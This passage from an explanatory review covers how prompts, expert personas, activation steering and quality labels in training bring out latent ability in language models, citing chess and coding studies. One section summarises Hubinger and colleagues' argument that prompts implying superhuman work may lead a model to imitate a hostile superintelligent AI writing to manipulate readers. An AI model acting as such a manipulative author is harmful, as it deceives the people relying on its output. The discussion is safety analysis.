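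Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each move. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts that had enough positions. On held-out positions, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share below 1200 still reached 80.0% when they trained the layers only on activations from the highest rating, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning how Maia-2 represents positions when it imitates a weak player.

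They also steered Maia-2's activations without retraining the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Making the features most closely associated with the relevant concept 2 to 20 times stronger raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features.

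The recovered shares in this table use Maia-2's 89.4% at ratings from 1800 to 1999 as the score in good context.

| Change to Maia-2 | Best moves at ratings below 1200 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0% |
| Random features strengthened | 16.3% | 3% |
| Concept features strengthened | 42.7% | 38% |
| Output layer retrained, highest rating only | 80.0% | 87% |
| Output layer retrained, all ratings | 82.8% | 91% |

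### Holding knowledge and acting on it

Jiao and colleagues conclude that Maia-2 keeps its knowledge of these concepts at low ratings but uses it differently. The probes support only part of this conclusion. The first part of the network processes the board without access to the ratings, and the later parts add to its output instead of replacing it. A simple fact about the board, such as an undefended queen, will therefore tend to stay in the activations at any rating. Finding it there is weak evidence of how the model chooses a move.

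At low ratings, Maia-2 may still represent which pieces are in danger but represent who is winning less accurately. When Tang and colleagues probed the model for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, accuracy rose with the rating the model was given, but it stayed flat for simple facts, such as whether a player can capture the queen. Stockfish's assessment depends partly on what might happen several moves later, and Jiao and colleagues left out concepts of this kind.

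The choice of positions also limits what the result shows. The test used only positions that Maia-2 got wrong at the lowest rating and right at the highest, which guaranteed both the low starting score and the ability to do better. Tang and colleagues found a switch from a worse move to the best one in only about 22% of positions, and Jiao and colleagues kept only those in which the worse move was a serious mistake. Their selection makes sense for studying latent ability, but a recovered share of 91% on these positions does not mean that Maia-2 has the latent ability to find the right move in 91% of the positions it gets wrong at low ratings.

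A more serious problem is that the selection of positions revealed part of the answer to the retrained output layers. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each layer only on positions in which the best move dealt with that layer's concept and Maia-2's low-rated move did not. One concept, for example, is that an opponent's piece on the square e5 has too few defenders. In every position for this concept, the best move takes advantage of that weakness, typically by capturing the piece. An output layer could do well by learning to favour captures on e5 without judging whether they are good moves, though it would still need the activations to choose the right capture.

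Jiao and colleagues checked whether the new layers had simply become better at chess. They tested each one on positions for other concepts, where on average it did worse than the original layer at ratings of 1200 and above. They take this as evidence that each layer had learned to use knowledge of one concept, but a layer that had learned to favor one kind of move would probably give the same result. A better test of how much chess knowledge Maia-2 has when it plays as a weak player would be to train and test a single output layer on all kinds of positions, including some in which the obvious capture is a mistake.

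Strengthening features is better evidence of latent ability because it does not change the weights and can only amplify features that the position has already activated. It would also pass the stricter test in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, which allows steering but not training. However, the experimenters had to know which concept mattered in each position, and they tuned the strength separately for each concept and rating. With that help, steering recovered a little over a third of the loss, close to the half that Karvonen recovered using the same vector for every position.

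### A general language model at the chessboard

Karvonen's models and Maia-2 were trained only on chess. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model that also plays chess well. He gave it the moves of real games that led to a puzzle and checked whether it found the winning continuation. He then used a program to find a different series of legal moves, however absurd, that led to the same position. In one series, a player gives up a queen to a pawn for nothing. After the absurd moves, the model solved only about half as many puzzles as after the real ones.

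This design is closer to the Codex experiment than Karvonen's is, because the position and the right answer stay the same and only the earlier moves change, so a strange position can't explain the drop. As Carlini noted, the model may have represented the players as weak, or the absurd moves may have made it represent the board less accurately. Repeating the test on an open model with a board probe would help separate these explanations. If the probe read the board equally well after both series of moves, the second would be less likely.

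In one of Carlini's examples, the prompt named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800, and began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second turn. The model replied by moving Black's king out too, which is just as bad. It could hardly have lost track of the board after three moves, but it may have copied the move from a well-known game of Carlsen's that began the same way.

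Skill is also easier to infer in chess than in most writing. A chess player has one aim, and nearly every move gives some evidence of how well they pursue it. A programmer may be careful about security but careless about edge cases, so a single direction from weak to strong may not exist for code. If it does, it will be harder to find. Lichess attaches ratings to its games, so Karvonen could sort them by skill before averaging the activations. GitHub has no such rating, and a vector built from files that someone sorted into good and bad might reflect their length or comment style more than whether the code works.

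## What instructions and expert framing recover

Karvonen restored about half of a chess model's lost strength by editing its activations, but most users of language models can change only the prompt. They can ask for good work, show examples of it, name an expert author or a respected source, or remove the poor material. If the model infers a likely author from the prompt, each of these changes the evidence for that inference. The measured gains are usually small, and prompts that claim expertise often help for another reason, such as making the task clearer.

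### Removing, asking and showing

Removing poor material from a prompt also removes the evidence it gives the model, whereas the other methods have to outweigh that evidence. In the example with careful and careless programmers, a favourable heading made little difference after three buggy functions. Deleting the functions would return the predicted bug rate to that of an empty file, which is the average of the two programmers' rates. Lowering it further would require correct examples, which Codex also needed to perform at its best. But deletion isn't always possible, for example when the new function has to call the faulty ones.

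A direct instruction gives a base model weaker evidence, and the instruction in the Codex experiment helped only a little. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, warn that asking GPT-3 to be thorough and "point out if I'm wrong" might produce a comic dialogue in which GPT-3 always says the user is wrong. They suggest instead starting a conversation between a teacher and a student, where patient correction is normal.

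Assistants are trained to follow instructions, so a request for care can work better. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* added a request for thoroughness and accuracy to HumanEval+ prompts. Averaged over the other variations in the prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 80.8% to 86.2%, while the newer GPT-4.1 stayed at 88.7%. A message about a production outage that threatened job loss raised GPT-4o's pass rate only to 83.5%. The request contained no information about the problems, so GPT-4o apparently had some ability that the ordinary prompt did not bring out.

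Some of these gains do not reflect latent ability. In the same study, the reasoning model o3-mini passed 59.8% of problems with a bare prompt and between 77% and 92% with any addition, whether a persona, an output format or a plea for urgency. Such different additions are unlikely to have improved its programming similarly. More likely, the bare prompt left the answer format unclear, or the program that extracted the code failed more often with the bare prompt.

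Worked examples show a model both what the task is and what good work looks like, and these effects are hard to separate. Reynolds and McDonell had two sizes of GPT-3 translate French into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human translation. One prompt only labelled the lines "French:" and "English:". Another said that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase".

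| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain labels, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain labels, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The "masterful translator" prompt beat OpenAI's format by 14.2 points on the larger model, but plain labels scored slightly higher. On the smaller model, the translator prompt gained 10.6 points over OpenAI's format, and labels alone gained 7.6. With OpenAI's format and no examples, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of translating. Most of the gain therefore came from making it clear that an English sentence should follow. Adding a single example lowered the scores because the models treated it and the new sentence as parts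 of one story.

Similar doubts apply to a result for code. *StarCoder* (2023), a report on an open code model, describes a prompt with the file name `solutions/solution_1.py` and the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". Unlike the comment in the Codex experiment, this one did not mention bugs. The prompt raised StarCoder's pass rate on HumanEval from 33.6% to 40.8%, or about 12 more of the 164 problems. The developers had tried such prompts because models sometimes left functions empty or wrote a note saying to insert code there. A file of solutions rarely contains empty functions, so the gain may come from fewer empty answers rather than better programming. The same prompt made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, the model the developers built StarCoder from. Without the file name, the prompt lowered CodeGen's score to 28.1%.

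### Expert personas

A persona prompt tells the model who it is, as in "You are an expert in biology". Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) reported an early favourable result for such prompts in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They gave Vicuna-13B, a small open assistant, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and asked which answer it would choose if it were a certain person. The model did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one.

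But Salewski and colleagues compared the expert personas with neutral ones such as "average student", rather than with a prompt that had no persona. The wrong persona may therefore have lowered accuracy while the right one left it unchanged. Another of their tests shows how much a persona can lower performance. ChatGPT described types of car while playing people of different ages, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier identified about 4% of the cars when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9% when it played a twenty-year-old. The phrase that set the age to two hid most of ChatGPT's ability, even though ChatGPT was doing what the prompt asked.

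Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared 162 personas, from "lawyer" to "mother", with a prompt that had no persona. They used 2,410 MMLU questions and open assistants from four model families. No persona did significantly better than the prompt without one, and some did worse. Personas that matched the subject did slightly better than the others. Telling the model whom it was talking to also worked slightly better than telling it who it was, which is odd if personas work by changing the predicted author. The Wharton School's report *Playing Pretend* (2025) likewise found that expert personas do not improve factual accuracy.

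Choosing the best persona for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy significantly, but Zheng and colleagues' methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than picking one at random. The gain probably resembles that from making many attempts. If a model had a 5% chance of answering a question correctly with any given persona, and these chances were independent, at least one of the 162 personas would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

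*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found slightly better results in a test of nine open assistants on 27 tasks. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when the persona was an expert in a fairly specific field, such as ancient history instead of history. With even narrower experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

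Irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour did more harm, lowering accuracy by up to almost 30 points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result from each group of names or colours, which exaggerates the typical effect, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Since a favourite colour is not evidence of skill, some of the effect of personas on assistants must have another cause.

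In 2026, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested the persona of a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. The persona changed the average pass rates of four ordinary assistants by no more than 1.7 points. When the prompt also demanded JSON, a structured data format, and asked for accuracy, GPT-4o-mini passed 73.2% of problems, compared with 73.8% for the bare prompt. The additions' separate gains did not carry over to the combined prompt, which scored 12.2 points below what the sum of their separate effects would predict.

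Personas can improve the style of an answer while lowering its accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks graded by another model, expert personas raised scores for writing and extracting information but lowered them for coding. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

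In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which people had assigned the model a role, and ran each request with and without the role on eight assistants. Another model graded both answers against the same checklist, and a program checked explicit requirements such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points.

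| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Explicit requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +6.1 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +6.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +8.0 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

The gains in depth are the best evidence that a claimed expert author can bring out ability in an assistant. They remained after Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length. However, the grading model did not look anything up, and it may have rewarded expert vocabulary rather than expertise. Ji and colleagues also report that roles led models to invent specifics. For example, one answer written as a cardiologist cited a made-up reference. Scores for invented specifics changed by less than 2.5 points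 on average, and two models improved slightly, so this drawback is much less certain than the loss on explicit requirements.

The effect of an expert role may also depend on the type of question. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), the role made almost no difference on 850 requests for advice, where the average score was 4.387 with it and 4.376 without. On 284 conceptual questions, the role lowered the average from 4.435 to 4.330, often by adding jargon and unnecessary detail.

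An improvement credited to a claim of expertise can also come from something else in the prompt. The post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes games in which an early ChatGPT was told "You are a chess grandmaster". It made legal moves for 20 to 30 turns, whereas with an ordinary conversational prompt it broke the rules by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another. But the grandmaster prompt also included the full record of the game before every move. The author thinks this made the difference, because it resembled the game records in the training data. These were only a few games, and with the grandmaster prompt ChatGPT played at a rating of about 1000, far below grandmaster level.

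### Why base models and assistants may differ

Nearly all of the persona tests used AI assistants and started from an ordinary prompt with no poor work in it. Both choices make a large gain from adding a persona less likely.

In the example with two equally likely programmers, a heading that favoured the careful one by 3 to 1 lowered the predicted bug rate from 22.5% to about 14%. Suppose post-training has already put 95% of the weight on the careful programmer. The rate then starts at 6.8%, and the same heading lowers it only to 5.6%. The heading is equally strong evidence in both cases, but in the second there is less weight left to shift to the careful programmer.

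Karvonen's skill vector also helped the chess models far more after random moves than from the usual starting position. Expert personas might likewise help an assistant mainly when something in its context has made its work worse. The persona studies don't test this, so they don't show how much of the lost quality a persona recovers.

A persona prompt may also give a base model the wrong evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. Biology textbooks rarely contain the sentence "You are an expert in biology", so a base model could take it as the start of a role-playing game or a collection of prompts. An author's name or a journal title would fit expert writing better.

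Hu and colleagues suggest another reason why personas can harm assistants. They think a persona strengthens behaviour from post-training, such as adopting a tone or refusing a harmful request, but weakens recall of facts from pre-training. In their tests, personas reduced MMLU accuracy more and improved safety more in models with more training in following system prompts. The rest of their evidence is weaker. They classify "reasoning", where scores rose, as dependent on post-training, and "math", where scores fell, as dependent on pre-training. The differing results seem to be the only reason for classifying the two skills differently.

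Hu and colleagues also tested models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Every persona raised these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science. Even the writing expert persona raised coding scores, so the claimed expertise cannot have been the main cause. The researchers think the added context encouraged longer chains of reasoning.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving a base model and its assistant version the same coding tasks after correct and faulty functions, with and without a line naming an expert author. If the line works by changing the predicted author, it should help the base model more than the assistant in an otherwise empty file, and help the assistant mainly after faulty code. If it works as an instruction to adopt a style, the amount of faulty code should matter much less.

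### Conditioning on strong human work

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed a much more ambitious use of framing, which was to obtain useful research from a model. Their main example was research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They treated a pre-trained model as a predictor of the world, including the people who write text and the process that collects it. A prompt then acts as an observation that certain text exists, and the model predicts what would come next in a world that contains it. If the prompt implies that excellent researchers wrote the document, the prediction should contain better research.

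Hubinger and colleagues tried this with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. That was a reasonable prediction, because a real article with this title would probably not have contained a full solution. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. This time the model wrote an introduction stating that the report "presents a full solution".

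The new text sounded more confident but contained no solution, only a promise of principles and strategies. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they got a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, which need not be the model's best attempt at solving it. A title is evidence of what an author claims, and confident claims to have solved a famous problem may even be more common among poor researchers than good ones. If so, the title would make the model more likely to write as a poor researcher would. The name of a respected organisation is better evidence of skill, but a parody can use it too.

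The method did not work on the base model davinci. When Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their prompts on it at a temperature of zero, it tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages. Base models often repeat themselves at that setting, so a higher temperature might have worked better. The demonstration therefore relies on a model with post-training, although the theory is mainly about models without it. An earlier version of the paper used a future date instead of the organisation's name, but Hubinger and colleagues removed that example when further tests left them unsure that the date had any real effect.

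More detail in the prompt can rule out some unwanted authors. For example, a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" might be an April Fools' joke. To make this less likely, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence that the post was online on other days, along with technical reviews and reports from reliable news outlets. Attaching dates and web addresses to the training text would also help. But this evidence only shows what people wrote about the textbook, so the model still has to infer whether the textbook is good.

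### When the likeliest author is an AI

Signs of higher quality can also make it less likely that a human produced the work. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the best explanation for such a game would have been exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have been played by a computer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program played one in every 10,000 games in the training data and always reached a certain standard, while people reached it once in a million games. A game of that standard would be about 100 times as likely to come from the program as from a person. The higher the standard a prompt implies, the more likely an AI author becomes. As AI systems improve and write more of the text online, an AI author becomes likely at lower standards too.

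Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this in text-davinci-002, which ended an article about the future of AI with the words "This article was written by an AI writer." The evidence is thin, because the model answered "Sophia" when they asked about the author at the start of the article. OpenAI had also trained the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

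Predicting an AI author could make a model's output better or worse. Chess programs play better than any person, but a model that has seen many mediocre articles by older models might write another mediocre one. Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about hostile authors. If the prompt says that someone solved alignment within a year, one explanation is that a superintelligent AI wrote the supposed solution to manipulate its readers. A model imitating that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent itself, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to imitate it.

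The risk depends on how unlikely the document is. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and 1 in 10,000 to people producing the document without one. If the AI would certainly produce this document, the odds are 10 to 1 that the AI wrote it. If it would do so only one time in a hundred, the odds are 10 to 1 that people wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the first case is realistic if the AI knows what people will ask for.

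They discuss several remedies and find problems with each:

- The prompt could describe a world where advanced AI is less likely, such as one in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. They even consider a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. This does not help if the model thinks a hostile AI may exist already.
- Developers could train the model only on older text, from a time when such an AI was less likely. They would have to give up a lot of useful data.
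- Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict it. Some would probably slip through, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
- The prompt could say that AI companies have adopted a safer way of building AI. Someone would first have to know of one.
- Researchers could split a problem into small parts and have the model predict the work on each separately, so that no single prompt is too unlikely. They could not feed the results into new prompts, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. Each extra sample might also be another chance to get a hostile author.
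- The model could write only proofs that a computer can check. Very little of the research that people want takes this form.

The argument assumes that a model assigns fairly consistent probabilities to very unlikely events, which Hubinger and colleagues' own tests give some reason to doubt. When they asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper articles were authentic, it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted the same article dated 2100. A model this inconsistent might not infer a hostile author where a perfect predictor would, but it might not infer an excellent human researcher either. The inconsistency therefore weakens the case for the method as well as the case for the danger.

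### Framing within the range of human work

The last remedy Hubinger and colleagues propose is to ask for no better work than the model can produce. They would write a series of prompts describing increasingly good work, measure the model's performance on each, and stop when it no longer improves. Asking for more than that makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the result. They hope that careful prompts could reach the level of the best work that any person or group could conceivably produce, and they think conditioning becomes unsafe beyond that level.

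Measured gains from framing cover only a small part of this range. The most encouraging gain comes from the experiment Andreas described, in which including a truthful expert in the prompt led a model to give more true answers. Those questions had well-known wrong answers, so the model could improve by no longer repeating common misconceptions. A difficult proof or program also requires skill, which a respected name cannot supply. Even when the model has the skill, expert framing may not outweigh poor work later in the prompt. In Carlini's chess example, naming Kasparov and Carlsen at the top of the prompt did not stop the model from answering a joke opening with an equally bad move.

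The stopping rule also requires a reliable measure of quality. A programmer can write "correct implementation" above a function and run tests to see whether the words helped. Research on an unsolved problem has no such tests, and experts may take months to judge it. Revising the prompt could therefore keep making the reports more impressive long after the research in them had stopped improving.

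## Labelling training text by quality

A sign of quality is useful in a prompt only if it appears in the training data, and a phrase like "correct implementation" is a weak sign because careless programmers write it too. Chen and colleagues suggested that developers address this when they prepare the data. They could remove buggy and insecure code, or label all the code by quality and ask for the high label when the model is in use. Models trained with labels respond to them, and in 2026 one team used them to raise scores on programming tests. It is much less clear whether a label can outweigh buggy functions that are already in the file.

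### From score to prompt

The labelling method, known as conditional training, has four steps:

1. A program or another model scores each piece of text, which can be a whole document or a single line.
2. The developers turn the score into a short marker, such as "good" or "bad", and put it in front of the text.
3. They train the model to predict all of the text, good and bad. The marker is part of the context, so the model learns that bugs are more common after "bad" than after "good".
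4. The user, or the software around the model, puts the "good" marker where the model is about to write.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text with such markers, which they called control codes. The codes used information that already came with the text, including the name of the site or collection, the web address, and the rating in a product review. The model wrote praise for a hair product when given the codes for a review with a rating of 5.0, and a complaint about a flimsy phone case when the rating was 1.0. But a rating describes the product, not the writing, and Keskar and colleagues did not measure the quality of the samples they showed. StarCoder's developers later used an existing label for code, placing the number of stars a project had on GitHub in front of some of its files.

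A trained label can be stronger evidence of quality than a sentence in a prompt because the developers control how closely the label correlates with good work. Nothing ensures that a comment promising correct code appears above correct code, but a scorer assigns labels in the same form across the whole training set. A label can also describe only the next function, whereas a heading describes the file or its author.

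The table adds labels to the example of careful programmers, who write bugs in 5% of their functions, and careless programmers, who write bugs in 40%. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Predicted bug rate in an empty file | Predicted bug rate after three buggy functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 39.9% |
| Heading, 3 times as common above careful work | 13.8% | 39.8% |
| Nine tenths of careless files removed from training | 8.2% | 39.3% |
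| File label, 99 times as common above careful work | 5.4% | 34.3% |
| Function label, right 80% of the time | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| Function label, right 95% of the time | 1.5% | 3.4% |

Removing most of the carelessly written files from the training data helps a lot when the model starts from an empty file. It hardly helps when the prompt already contains three buggy functions, because they suggest that the author is one of the few careless ones left in the data. Even a very reliable quality label on the file does little better in that case, for the same reason.

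If the scorer that labels functions is right 95% of the time, a correct function is 19 times as likely as a buggy one to be labelled "good", so the label divides the odds of a bug by 19. The model can still treat the author as careless and predict one of that author's better functions. The label can even bring the bug rate below the careful author's 5%, which evidence about the author alone could not do.

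### Labelling compared with filtering

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared labelling with filtering in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. They labelled the text by putting a good or bad marker before every sentence or line, which they found worked substantially better than marking whole documents. They filtered it by discarding the documents with the worst average scores and repeating the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens.

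One task was to avoid offensive text. A classifier scored each sentence in the training data and later scored the models' output, with 1 meaning certainly offensive. The output averaged 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the labelled model when it started from the good marker, although both had trained on the same offensive text. Labelling also gave the best balance on this task between avoiding offensive text and keeping general ability.

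The labels had their full effect only when they were present from early in training. In a second task, which was to avoid revealing personal information, labelling throughout training lowered the score to 0.0013. When Korbak and colleagues trained an ordinary model first and added labels only for the second half of training, the score was 0.0018, and with labels only for the last tenth it was 0.0023.

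The third task used 1.5 million Python files. A program checked each line against PEP 8, the official style guide for Python, and a line got the good marker only if it broke no rules. The labelled model broke fewer rules than an ordinary one, and the filtered model broke fewer still. On HumanEval, the labelled model solved fewer problems than the ordinary model, while the filtered model matched the ordinary one at pass@100. But filtering made the model's predictions match those of a much larger Codex model significantly less closely, which is another measure of ability, so it is unclear which method preserved more ability.

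This result is only weak evidence against labelling code for correctness. A style checker would hardly distinguish the buggy and corrected versions of the planets function, because they are laid out in much the same way. The HumanEval test also put the labelled model at a disadvantage. In training, 99% of lines had their own marker, but in the test Korbak and colleagues put one good marker at the start and blocked any others. The model therefore had to write whole functions in a format that was almost absent from its training data.

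Filtering may also leave a model unprepared for poor text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes models trained on collections with different shares of documents whose tokens had been shuffled. Models trained on a smaller share generally made better predictions, even on collections with a larger share, but models trained on no shuffled documents were an exception. Shuffled text is much cruder than buggy code, but a coding model will still have to work in its users' faulty files, and labelling lets it learn what such files look like.

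Developers can combine labelling with filtering. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document, much as Hubinger and colleagues had proposed. Their model, with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text, averaged 56.7% on ten sets of questions, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model and 56.0% for one trained on the best 70% of a larger pool of documents. But the pool had already been through a similar filter, so there was probably little left to gain from filtering again. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels can add to the benefits of filtering, not that they are generally better.

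### Asking for the high label

The best evidence that labels can improve code comes from *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had an existing language model rate training documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. They turned the overall rating into one of five labels, from "low" to "high". They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labelling only certain collections of maths and code. The table compares this model with one trained on the same documents without labels.

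| Test | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.4% | 42.7% |

Cui and colleagues also put the labels in the ordinary model's prompts, so the labelled model's advantage does not come just from having extra words in its prompt. In another experiment, they continued training an existing model on labelled maths or code. Without a label in the prompt, it did about as well as a model with ordinary training. The gain therefore depended on the label being in the prompt, as one would expect if the label brings out latent ability.

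They also replaced the labels with one- or two-sentence critiques explaining why a document was good or bad. At test time, the prompt contained a critique describing the kind of work they wanted. This raised the average score by 2.6 points compared with other forms of feedback. A critique can separate qualities that a single label combines, such as clear writing and a wrong result.

The benefit was smaller when the data was already good, because the examples differed less in quality. When Cui and colleagues used labels in supervised fine-tuning, average scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. Coding scores fell by 0.9 points on one of these datasets, which its makers had filtered heavily.

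Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether a label has more effect on a model trained on labelled text than on an ordinary model. They made up a suitable web address for each set of questions, such as factquizmaster.com for common knowledge questions, and gave the same addresses to both models. The addresses raised the ordinary model's average score by 0.1 points and the labelled model's by 0.5. They did not try several addresses and pick the best, but they trained each model only once, so a difference this small could be partly noise.

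The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model scored 4.0 to 7.3 points higher with the trivia site's address than with 4chan's on all four tests that Gao and colleagues tried. A trivia site's address also suggests that a short answer should follow a question, so some of the gain may come from making the task clearer, as it did with the "masterful translator" prompt for GPT-3.

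### Labels as a help in learning

Labels can also help a model learn, even if nobody uses them in a prompt later. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they stored. One eighth of the tokens described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk text about so many people that the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. The junk text reduced the amount the model stored about the first group by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on that group alone. When every biography in the first group began with a special token, the reduction was only a factor of 2. With the token and 300 appearances per person, there was no reduction.

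Nothing in the data stated that the token meant "useful". The model apparently learned to store more from documents that began with it because the facts in them came up again. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that web addresses could help models find reliable sources in the same way. That goes a little beyond the experiment, because the junk biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones. Their facts only recurred less often, so a website that kept repeating a falsehood would also count as useful by this measure.

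Gao and colleagues found further evidence that labels don't need to be meaningful to help during training. When they replaced each web address with a random string, the model's average score was still 56.7%. It was enough that the strings showed which documents came from the same place. Meaning does matter to users, though, because they can't tell which random string to ask for.

Results for quality scores as labels are less consistent. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that labelling text with web addresses sped up training, but quality scores made no noticeable difference. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that the effect of quality scores depended on how finely they were divided. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than one without labels when scores were rounded to whole numbers. With scores given to one decimal place, it needed only 60 billion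 tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

The failure of the rounded scores is weak evidence against a simple good or bad label. Fan and colleagues used a collection of educational web pages that already excluded pages scoring below 3 out of 5, so the rounded labels could only separate good pages from slightly better ones. They also left the label empty during testing, so their results show how fast the model learned but not how it responds to a request for high quality.

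### When the label is missing

A model that always sees labels in training can do badly without them. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on text labelled with web addresses and tested it without any, its average score was 50.3%, more than 5 points below the ordinary model's. They fixed this by leaving out the addresses for the last 10% of training, which produced the 56.7% reported above. Spreading the same amount of unlabelled text throughout training worked nearly as well, at 56.4%.

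*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied the cause with artificial languages. The researchers generated text from a grammar with five levels and two possible sets of rules at each, giving 32 combinations. A full label showed which set applied at every level, and a partial label covered only the first three. For models trained with labels, half of the training text had them. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether it could complete the sequence grammatically.

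| Length of the prompt | No labels in training | Partial labels | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 tokens | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 tokens | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 tokens | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Probes suggested that the short prompts failed because, after 5 tokens, the activations of the models with partial or full labels contained almost no information about which rules were in use. The label often supplied the rules, so these models had less need to work them out from the text. With longer prompts they caught up with the unlabelled model, and the model with partial labels did slightly better than it.

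Some of this might help a developer who wants to fix quality matching. A model that relies on the label to judge quality should rely less on the code above the task, so buggy functions there might do less harm. The drawback would appear when a user gives the model a short description and no label. Software can add the label automatically, but people will often run a publicly released model without it. The labels in the grammars were also always correct, unlike those on real code, so it was safer for a model to depend on them.

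### When the label is wrong

In the invented example, lowering the scorer's accuracy from 95% to 80% raises the bug rate after three buggy functions from 3.4% to 14.2%. Real scorers may do more harm than this, because their mistakes are not random. If a scorer catches every crash but no off-by-one errors, a model prompted with its "good" label will write code that rarely crashes but still returns wrong answers, which are harder for users to notice than crashes.

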